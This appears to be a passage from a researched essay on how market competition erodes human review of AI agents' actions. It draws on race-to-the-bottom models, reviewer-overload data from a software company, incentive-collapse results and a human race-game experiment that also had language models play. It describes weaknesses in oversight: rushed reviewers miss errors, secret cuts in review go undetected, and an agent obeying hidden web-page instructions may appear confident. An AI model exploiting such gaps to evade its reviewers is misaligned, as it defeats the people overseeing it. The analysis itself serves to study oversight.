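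The slope can also be negative, meaning that laboratories slow down when a rival speeds up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories follow a small change by one of them only if the prize is large enough, and the required size rises with the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, the rival always follows, but with five, the prize must be worth more than 15 times what a laboratory keeps without it. If the prize is smaller than required, the slope is negative and a ratchet cannot start.

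The response may also depend on who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the weaker state cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage.

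### Two stable levels

When the slope changes along the way, two different levels of review can both be stable. Suppose each of two companies has this best response, which consists of two straight lines:

- 0.6 + 0.25 × the rival's share, if the rival reviews at least half of its actions
- 0.1 + 0.5 × the rival's share, if the rival reviews less than half

The break could represent customers who tolerate a modest delay but leave when a competitor is much faster. If both companies review 0.8, neither wants to change, because 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The same is true at 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Both levels are stable because each line has a slope below 1.

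Companies that start at full review settle at 0.8. If a price war forces one of them down to 0.4 for a few months, the rival's best response is 0.3, the first company then prefers 0.25, and both drift towards 0.2. They stay there after the price war ends, even though the cost of errors and customers' behaviour are the same as before. To get back to 0.8, one company would have to raise its level of review to at least 0.5 and accept lower profits until the other responded.

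A race with only two options can have the same structure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what players earn if they play safe or unsafe throughout. Two safe players earn 59 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. An unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe player and 68 against another unsafe one, but only if it avoids a disaster. At a 70% risk of disaster, its average earnings fall to 36.5 and 20.4. Each player then does best by matching the other's choice, so there is one equilibrium where both play safe and another where both play unsafe. Both equilibria exist as long as the risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%.

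The calculation also covers a population in which the more successful behaviour spreads. With its payoffs at a 70% risk, safe play takes over if more than 40% of players are safe, and unsafe play takes over if fewer are.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh derive two such outcomes from a race in which two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it stays constant during a pause. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than the threshold. (This g is not the speed gain in the illustrative market.)

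A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, where it can happen at any moment. The hazard, or the danger per unit of time, never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firm pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up, because the firm still has the risky system.

A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Development itself costs nothing, and since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

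The paper compares two rules of behaviour. Under the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. Under the *pacing profile*, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g, the rate at which safety improves. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up. A firm that is behind always races. The leader may race for a while but then holds back until the other firm draws level.

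A constant hazard λ (lambda) makes the choice between them easy to follow. If both firms pace from the threshold, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without danger. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, but the hazard takes away λ. Pacing is therefore better for both when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α of its own profit growth and avoids the hazard for a while. Its rival's capability grows just as fast either way. Racing on is therefore the better choice when

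λ < (1 − g)α

These two conditions create three regions. Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing. Above (1 − g)α, the racing profile is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't. Between the two values, both profiles are equilibria. This middle region is (1 − g)β wide, which is the profit growth a firm keeps when its rival slows down too. A firm that slows alone doesn't keep this growth, so its best choice in this region depends on what it expects its rival to do.

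If the hazard rises with distance, the same conditions apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1, the discount rate is 3 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. One firm starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. The table gives its expected payoff per unit of initial profit. The last figure follows from the paper's formulas.

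| What the leader does | What its rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races throughout | 0.3448 |
| Paces until its rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until it catches up, then paces | 0.3699 |

The leader holds back only if it expects its rival to pace itself after catching up, because holding back against a rival that never stops would just give away the lead. The rival has a reason to hurry while it is behind, because the leader would have to wait longer if it were slow.

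Pacing can also start too late. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they would lose so much growth by waiting, and be in danger for so long, that the leader keeps racing even under the pacing profile. So if two companies drift into danger before seeking an agreement, neither may want to stop.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up only a tenth of its speed. But racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is low enough, however close g comes to 1.

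Safety progress helps less in other models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which has no threshold, racing laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, much as they do when safety spending rises. If that research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would fall to 63% if the laboratories did not speed up. Stafford and colleagues find that making the riskiest technologies safer can even backfire when states are not deploying them. In both models, safety makes speed less risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it also raises the speed at which firms can move without any danger.

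Firms can also base their choices on what their rival did in the past. Each could pace until either firm races, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. When the hazard is below the lower boundary and firms care little enough about distant profits, no threat helps, and every equilibrium from a level start on the threshold is a race.

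The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted harm to the public. The model has only two firms, and the paper does not establish that the same regions exist with five.

### Cuts that rivals cannot see

The threat of a response deters a firm from racing only if its rival can see it racing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag, Λ, before a firm's capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A firm that races secretly for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)Λ, and keeps it even if the other firm then races too.

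The next table applies the paper's formula to its example, with a constant hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, but a short lag is enough to end pacing where firms only slightly prefer it to racing. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm keeps to the threshold even when nobody is monitoring it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The paper suggests that placing an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, inside each company could shorten the lag.

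Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a lag that is harmless at the start of an agreement can become too long later. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and one of them is six months behind. If it secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme started after a year of compliance would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years would catch up in 5.7.

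In Gan's example, which uses invented payoffs, a country earns 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from an undetected breakout and 1.0 from an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. As the time for catching up shrinks, achieving that chance takes more monitoring, which costs more money. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what cooperation is worth to either country. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. An open race remains an equilibrium even while the agreement could work.

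A promise to keep approval gates could weaken in the same way. The agent that spends one minute working on each action and nine waiting for approval becomes 10 times as fast without review. If a better model cuts the minute of work to six seconds, dropping review makes the agent 91 times as fast. Each week of secretly skipping review then brings in more, so rivals have to notice sooner to deter it.

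A company in the illustrative market gains from a secret cut in review only if the cut stays hidden long enough. At a decisiveness of 1, two companies with full review each earn 5 a year. If one secretly cuts its share to 0.64, it earns 5.44 a year until the other finds out. If both then settle at 0.63 for good, each earns 4.67 a year. For a company that values income a year from now at 90% of income today, the cut is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about 5.4 years. For a company that values next year's income at half of today's, perhaps because it may not survive that long, the cut has to stay hidden for more than about 10 months.

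Repetition can therefore sustain full review in a market where a single choice would not. Higher decisiveness hardly changes the limits, because it raises both the reward for cheating and the harm from the later loss of review. At a decisiveness of 4, the limits are 6.1 years and 11 months. But a rival has to be able to tell that review has fallen. Customers can see faster delivery, but it could also come from a better model.

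### When stopping is final

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paused firm can always start again, but in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) stopping is permanent. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses only when to stop. Danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends between two points. The *floor* is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, which is different from the legal or zero floor of an oversight share. The *ceiling* is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop. At that point the hazard outweighs the proportional rise in profit from going further. Neither firm goes beyond the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

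In one of the paper's examples, advancing by one unit enlarges a firm's market by about 35%, and the firm's share of that market depends on its lead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. A parameter γ (gamma) measures how strongly a lead affects market share, much as decisiveness does.

| Strength of the contest, γ | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 |
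| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 |

Without a contest, rivalry adds nothing and the firms stop at 1.01. A stronger contest raises the highest level at which they can stop, possibly by a lot, but not indefinitely. The lowest level eventually falls, because a firm far ahead in a steep contest already has nearly the whole market.

This result is weaker when firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If it is short enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, though somewhat late, because each firm would rather stop second.

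Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, every equilibrium at low trust is an endless race, while at moderate trust both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster news about the rival can then destroy an agreement to stop together, because it tempts a firm to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still.

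In the main model, a higher hazard always shortens the race. The conclusion considers a different kind of danger, which depends on the highest level of technology reached and never goes away. Stopping then prevents only further increases. Firms that are level with each other stop when

proportional gain in profit ≤ growth of the hazard ÷ (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose the next step raises profit at a rate of 0.2, the hazard grows at a rate of 0.05 and the discount rate is 0.1. If the hazard is 0.1, the right side is 0.25 and the firms stop. If the hazard is 0.4, the right side is only 0.10 and they continue, because a firm that already faces a high hazard has little future income left to protect. In this setting only growth in the hazard restrains the race, so a constant hazard does not restrain it at all, even if it is severe.

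Which case resembles oversight depends on how long errors last. A company that restores review prevents new mistakes immediately, as in the main model. But unreviewed code may stay in its products for years. If that code could ruin the company at any time, restoring review would remove little of the danger, and the company would have less reason to pay for it.

### How far speed can stand in for oversight

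*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a firm's development speed, not its oversight share. The model fits oversight more closely if we read capability as autonomy, speed as the rate at which a deployer removes approval gates, and the safety threshold as the autonomy that the AI system's proven reliability justifies. Pacing then means removing gates only as fast as the evidence of reliability improves, and racing means removing them as fast as possible.

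This reading fits the erosion of oversight better than its restoration. A firm that pauses gives up only growth and keeps its capability and current profits, whereas a deployer that restores review slows the work it is doing today. In the illustrative market at a decisiveness of 1, if one company alone returns from 0.63 to full review, its annual profit falls immediately from 4.67 to 4.23.

Restoring review may also take time, because the reviewers may have left and new ones need training. If the rival is willing to follow but needs six months to rebuild its team, the first company loses 0.22 during that time. Once both have full review, each earns 0.33 a year more than before, so the first company needs another eight months to recover its loss. If rebuilding took two years, recovering the loss would take about another 2.6 years.

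Companies can cut oversight immediately, so the threat to answer a rival's cut with another remains credible. But mistakes become harder to reverse. If a company wrongly concludes that its rival has dropped review and dismisses its own reviewers in response, both may need years to rebuild their oversight. Companies that foresee this might be slower to make the first cut.

In other respects, restraint should be easier to sustain in the review of AI work than in AI development, because a company that skips approvals is faster only while it skips them, while a laboratory that races in secret keeps its lead after its rivals find out. The company can keep an advantage, though, if the extra work it gets done builds something lasting, such as a larger product or customers who are slow to leave.

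The danger may also be less widely shared than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back because a disaster ends the profits of both. If a coding agent deletes its own company's files, the rival loses nothing, and the company has the same reason to review the agent's work whether or not others review theirs. The model fits better where one deployer's error can hurt all of them, as when two rival states let weapons fire without human approval and either could start a war by accident.

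## Limits of the human reviewer

The models so far assume that reviewers catch every error in the actions they review. Real reviewers miss some, and they miss more when they are rushed or bored. If d is the chance that a reviewer catches an error, effective oversight is s × d. If a deployer still sends every action to a person but d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its effective oversight halves.

### More output for the same reviewers

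The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of AI output that gets checked when reviewers are scarce. Machines can do a fraction m of the checking at any volume. People do the rest, as far as their time allows:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × capacity ÷ load

Capacity is the time reviewers have, and load is the time they would need to check everything that requires a person. If m is 0.2 and reviewers have time for half the load, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If volume then doubles, reviewers have time for only a quarter of the load, and the checked share falls to 0.4. The share that people check, the only part that counts towards s, falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The formula treats the number of reviewers as fixed when volume rises and leaves out how harmful the unchecked outputs are.

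An overloaded deployer can skip some reviews, which lowers s, or hurry through all of them, which lowers d. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions a week and 5% of them contain an error. Reviewers check every action and catch 80% of the errors, so they catch 40 and miss 10. Volume then doubles, reviewers spend half as long on each action, and the catch rate falls to 40%. Reviewers still catch 40 errors but now miss 60, and a manager who counted only the errors caught would not see the change.

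There is evidence that rushed review is worse, though halving the time for a review need not halve the catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for protecting institutions from floods of AI-written submissions, cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

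Peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, may be another example. Gan finds that the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence in their judgements. Naito reports an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. This evidence is only suggestive, because length and confidence are poor measures of how many mistakes reviewers catch.

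More accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of harmful approvals. In a hypothetical case from Naito, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. The error rate would have to fall to a third of its original level to keep them constant. Whether this makes people worse off depends on what the additional approvals are worth. If useful approvals also triple, the harm per useful approval falls by half. Naito argues that the total number of failures still matters where errors can be severe or irreversible.

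### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

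The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If each pull request counts as an action, the first row is close to the oversight share. The second row is a rough indicator of more careful review, and it fell by a larger proportion. The capacity formula fits this fall well. If each reviewer had written as many commented reviews as before, the commented share would have fallen to 39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 19%. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. However, comments do not measure d, because a reviewer can read code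 carefully and have nothing to say.

The company still merged most pull requests, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop.

These figures cannot show that review remained as good as before. The merge rate measures how often reviewers approve pull requests, so lenient review would keep it high. The share of reversals can fall because there are more pull requests, and reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. Neither measure covers undiscovered security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain. The figures are also consistent with AI reviewers replacing people successfully, or with the old human reviews having prevented few reversals.

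Part of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company started letting AI approve some changes. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. The decline therefore looks more like a result of general overload than of leniency towards AI. He and colleagues do not say whether competition lay behind the target.

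Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a human review throughout the period. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. The rate was below 30% for contributors the study calls fleet operators. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study detected any AI-written pull requests, so AI cannot explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people write with AI close without explicit review.

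### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Even reviewers with plenty of time may stop looking closely if they almost never find an error. As AI becomes more reliable, a company therefore has to pay more to keep people vigilant, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may then rationally delay using better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or accept occasional failures and drop human review.

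Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. An AI system makes an error with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort level e, which the employer cannot see. In their simplest specification, e is also the chance of catching an error, and effort costs the reviewer e²/2. Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. The output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it. A tiny increase ε in effort therefore raises expected pay by Rpε and costs eε. The reviewer stops at

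e = Rp

To keep the catch rate at 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 per output. The employer pays so much more because most of the pay rewards the reviewer for answers the AI got right.

Yin and colleagues also show that no payment rule based only on observed accuracy avoids this, although required pay may rise more slowly under other rules. Their result holds only if pay can never fall below zero. If the employer could fine a reviewer 50 for each missed error when p is 1%, it could get the same effort for an average net payment of 0.125. But the base pay would be 0.375 per output, so a single miss would cost the reviewer the base pay from 133 outputs, and few people would accept the job.

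The model also leaves out professional pride and the fear of dismissal, which may keep some reviewers alert without extra pay. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, summarised by Harvard D3, recruiters given lower-quality AI advice were less likely to choose the AI's recommended candidate automatically. This fits the idea that people relax when they trust a tool, though choosing a job candidate differs from approving an agent's actions.

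For a lone deployer, these costs strengthen the case for less review as AI improves. In the earlier cost model, better AI reduced the expected harm h but left the review cost c_r unchanged. If c_r also rises in proportion to 1/p, cutting the error rate p to a quarter of its value cuts the ratio of h to c_r to a sixteenth. The deployer may still send every action to a person because doing so looks responsible, while paying too little for anyone to read them.

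Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5. The bonus costs the employer 0.25 per task on average, however rarely the AI fails. The employer can also use the planted errors to estimate d directly. The method works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, and they spend some of their time on errors the employer already knows about.

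### Where reviewers come from

Reviewing AI output requires skill that people often acquire by doing the work themselves. Catalini and colleagues argue that human review therefore undermines its own supply of experts in two ways. In what they call the Missing Junior Loop, AI takes over the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn, so fewer people become experts. In the Codifier's Curse, experts turn what they know into data that trains their replacements.

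The first effect would take years to appear, so a company could cause a shortage of senior reviewers before seeing one. In Gan's model, the number of senior reviewers depends on how many beginners entered the profession one training period earlier. Suppose that training takes ten years, that 3.3% of senior reviewers leave each year (Gan's illustrative rate, if a period is a year), and that companies halve their intake of beginners from today on. The number of senior reviewers stays the same for ten years. It is about 14% lower after 20 years and 24% lower after 30, and it eventually approaches half its original level.

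Gan describes this prediction as untested. Employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations that mainly produce first drafts than in those that mainly judge them, but this was already true in 2012 and did not change noticeably after 2022. A test found no evidence of lower employment among young workers, though it could not measure hiring directly.

Skills can also fade among people who already have them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates what share of cases people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

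required share = f ÷ (gπ + f)

Here f is how fast skill fades, g is how much people learn from a case where the AI fails, and π is the AI's failure rate. If g is ten times f, people must work through 50% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. With the paper's figures for radiology, radiologists would have to read more than 90% of images without decisive help from AI.

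This result assumes that people learn more from the AI's failures than from its correct answers. The paper notes that the effect disappears if checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. A radiologist who reads an image unaided and then learns the diagnosis probably learns something either way, so the required share may be much lower.

Catalini and colleagues expect that practice on AI-generated cases could train people faster. The Codifier's Curse also helps review in one way, because automated checks improve when experts write down how they detect errors. This raises m in the capacity formula even as the number of experts falls. The danger is greatest for errors that only experienced people recognise and nobody has managed to describe.

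Competition could make companies less willing to pay to train beginners. A company that gives beginners work an agent could do faster bears the whole cost, while a rival may hire them once they are skilled. Each company then has too little reason to provide training, as with the verification tools that deployers share.

### Reviewing only risky actions, and automated checks

A deployer can respond to overload by reviewing only the riskiest actions. Suppose reviewers have time to check 200 of 1,000 actions thoroughly, and 50 of the 1,000 contain an error. If they choose actions at random, they will see about 10 errors. If a risk score puts 40 of the errors among the 200 riskiest actions, they can catch 40. The oversight share is 0.2 and s × d is the same in both cases. When some actions are more likely to contain errors than others, the share of errors caught is the better measure of effective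 oversight.

Selection also makes it cheaper to keep reviewers alert. The error rate among the actions they see is 20% instead of 5%, so pay based on accuracy can be a quarter as high. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) finds support for this approach in data on how people use AI predictions. People made less effort when the AI was confident, and the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and send the uncertain ones to people.

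Selective review depends on knowing which actions are risky. An agent's confidence may not show this, because an agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page may be just as confident as one that does its job properly. Selective review also only postpones the capacity problem. If volume doubles and the risk score works as before, the 400 risky actions contain 80 errors, but reviewers can check only half of those actions. They then catch 40 of the 100 total errors, compared with 40 of 50 before.

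Automated checks can keep up with volume where a machine can establish that an output is correct, as when a program confirms that the numbers in an invoice add up. In the capacity example, the checked share returns to 0.6 after volume doubles if m rises from 0.2 to about 0.47. The total recovers only because machines check more, while the share of output that people check falls from 40% to 13%.

Using one AI model to check another is less reliable, and Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence when both models have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same errors. Naito also argues, correctly, that where a person is accountable for the result, someone has to verify the AI checker as well. A person can do this by testing the checker on a sample, which need not grow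 as fast as the volume of output, though it has to be large to include rare errors.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends assigning each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, and extending an agent's autonomy one class of action at a time. Jarmak also distinguishes a gate, which stops any action the reviewer rejects, from advisory review, which lets the action go ahead anyway. Under advisory review, even a reviewer who catches every error provides no protection if the system ignores the rejections.

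Hiring more reviewers also helps, but perhaps not for long. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers and then keeping it constant postpones overload by only 2.6 years. If a deployer could also increase its reviewers by 30% a year, the load would never exceed their capacity.

### When rivals compete on volume

Naito limits his argument to fields in which anyone can submit work, such as patents and peer review, because an institution that controls its own volume can slow down. A company controls how much its agents produce, but if it has a rival, it loses customers when it slows down. It may also raise volume without deciding to review less.

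An invented example shows how this differs from removing approval gates. Two companies divide a market worth 10 a year in proportion to how much work their agents deliver. Both send every action to a person, so s is 1. Each company's reviewers can check one unit of work a year thoroughly. If the company delivers x units, where x is more than 1, they check everything more quickly and catch only a fraction 1/x of the errors. Missed errors cost the company 1.25 for each unit of work beyond the first. If its rival delivers y units, its profit is

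10x/(x + y) − 1.25(x − 1)

If both companies deliver one unit, each earns 5 and reviewers catch every error. But a company can earn 5.43 by delivering 1.83 units if its rival stays at one. In equilibrium both deliver two units, split the market equally and earn 3.75 each. The formal oversight share is still 1, but effective oversight is 0.5. A company without a rival would stay at one unit, because delivering more would not win it any customers.

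The fall could go further if the companies don't notice the missed errors. Reviewers in this example catch the same number of errors at any volume above one unit, so a company that judged its risk by that number would see no extra harm from growing and would expand until something else stopped it.

If the companies could hire enough reviewers to check each additional unit thoroughly for less than 1.25, they would do so, and d would stay at 1 as volume grew. The loss of oversight therefore depends on reviewers being scarce or expensive. If both companies expand at once, they compete for the same experts, and the number of experts depends partly on how many beginners companies trained years earlier.

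In the earlier models, oversight is low because deployers choose a lower s. Here neither company removes a gate, and an agreement to keep every gate would not change the outcome. To restore effective oversight, the companies would have to limit volume, agree on the reviewer time per unit of work, or improve the checks.

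## What experiments and company behaviour show

Whether competition pushes oversight to a floor depends on quantities that nobody has measured in a real market, such as decisiveness and the slope of a company's best response. A laboratory game gives a rough estimate of the slope. Usage records from coding agents show how much review people keep when they can choose, but not why they keep it.

### A race game with human players

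*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had 340 online participants play its race, the game that can settle with both players safe or both unsafe. Each participant ran a company with one rival. In every round, the two chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

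Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The experimenters set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 30% chance of losing everything.

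The fraction of Unsafe rounds can be interpreted as a measure of autonomy, because it takes intermediate values and raising it increases both speed and danger. But the game has no reviewers, and a company that loses the race suffers no consequences from its own recklessness, as in the 2013 race.

The earlier calculation showed that, for players who stick to one action throughout, safe and unsafe play are both equilibria only when the maximum risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%. The 10% group played below that range and the other two groups within it, so no group faced a risk at which safety was the only equilibrium.

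The prediction changes if players can respond to each other from round to round. For example, in a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and run only a 10% risk. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe and tying. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player does best to fall behind on purpose. By choosing Safe once and Unsafe eight times, the player loses the race but avoids the risk and earns 16.6 points, compared with an average of 6.8 for matching the rival.

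The paper therefore adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other starting Unsafe. It also models a population in which successful strategies spread. The next table compares the resulting predictions with what people did from the second round on. The population figures come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) and assume strong imitation of success.

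| Maximum risk | Equilibrium with copying | Unsafe share, population model | Unsafe share, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe throughout | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Unsafe throughout | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Safe throughout | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The predicted collapse of Unsafe play between 60% and 90% risk did not happen. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that the higher risk would make people safer, but they found no difference. The gap between these groups and the 10% group is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The researchers recruited the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their predictions, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

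The population model can reproduce the pattern only if imitation is very weak. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing two strategies adopts the one that earns 10 points more only about 52% of the time. A model this close to random copying will produce a mixture of Safe and Unsafe play under many payoffs, so its fit is little evidence that these strategies explain what people did.

### How strongly players followed their rivals

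In the main regression, people's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to about 70%.

If this estimate is read as the slope of a best response, the slope is about 0.2, far below 1, the value at which successive cuts would push oversight down to its minimum. If one company cut its oversight share by 0.1 for its own reasons and both companies had a slope of 0.2, its total cut would be about 0.104 and its rival's about 0.021. The other regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, implies a smaller slope of 0.07 to 0.14, and its estimate of the rival's effect falls just short of statistical significance.

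Neither number measures how companies respond. Each choice depends on the whole history of the game, and the researchers warn against reading the associations as causal. Participants also had about nine rounds to react, and the prize was small. A company that loses customers to a faster rival for two years may respond more strongly than a participant who has just seen a stranger choose the riskier option.

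The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and with so many possible combinations of past moves and positions, one result near the threshold of significance could easily be due to chance.

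Models of technology races also give conflicting results on this point. In the 2013 race model, weak teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability, but Stafford and colleagues find that a state far behind a moderately hostile rival holds back from taking risks. The experiment does not clearly support either result.

### An average can hide extremes

The average Unsafe share across all three groups was 58%, but Pham and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, find that individual shares cover nearly the whole range at every level of risk. The average therefore does not mean that most participants chose Unsafe in roughly half of their rounds. Based on how participants played, Pham and colleagues classed about 50% as opening aggressively and then tending to follow the rival, and 39% as starting cautiously. They describe this classification as noisy.

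Average harm depends on how oversight is spread across companies, as well as on the average oversight share. In the illustrative market, with L = 5, a company that reviews half of its actions does harm worth 0.625, and one that reviews nothing does harm worth 2.5. If half the companies review everything and the other half review nothing, the average oversight share is 0.5, the same as if every company reviewed half of its actions, but the average harm is 1.25, twice as high.

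Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game, each against itself. Across seven models, the average Unsafe share in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The table shows the shares by maximum risk for the five models whose results the paper breaks down this way, with 20 players in each cell.

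| Maximum risk | People, from round 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

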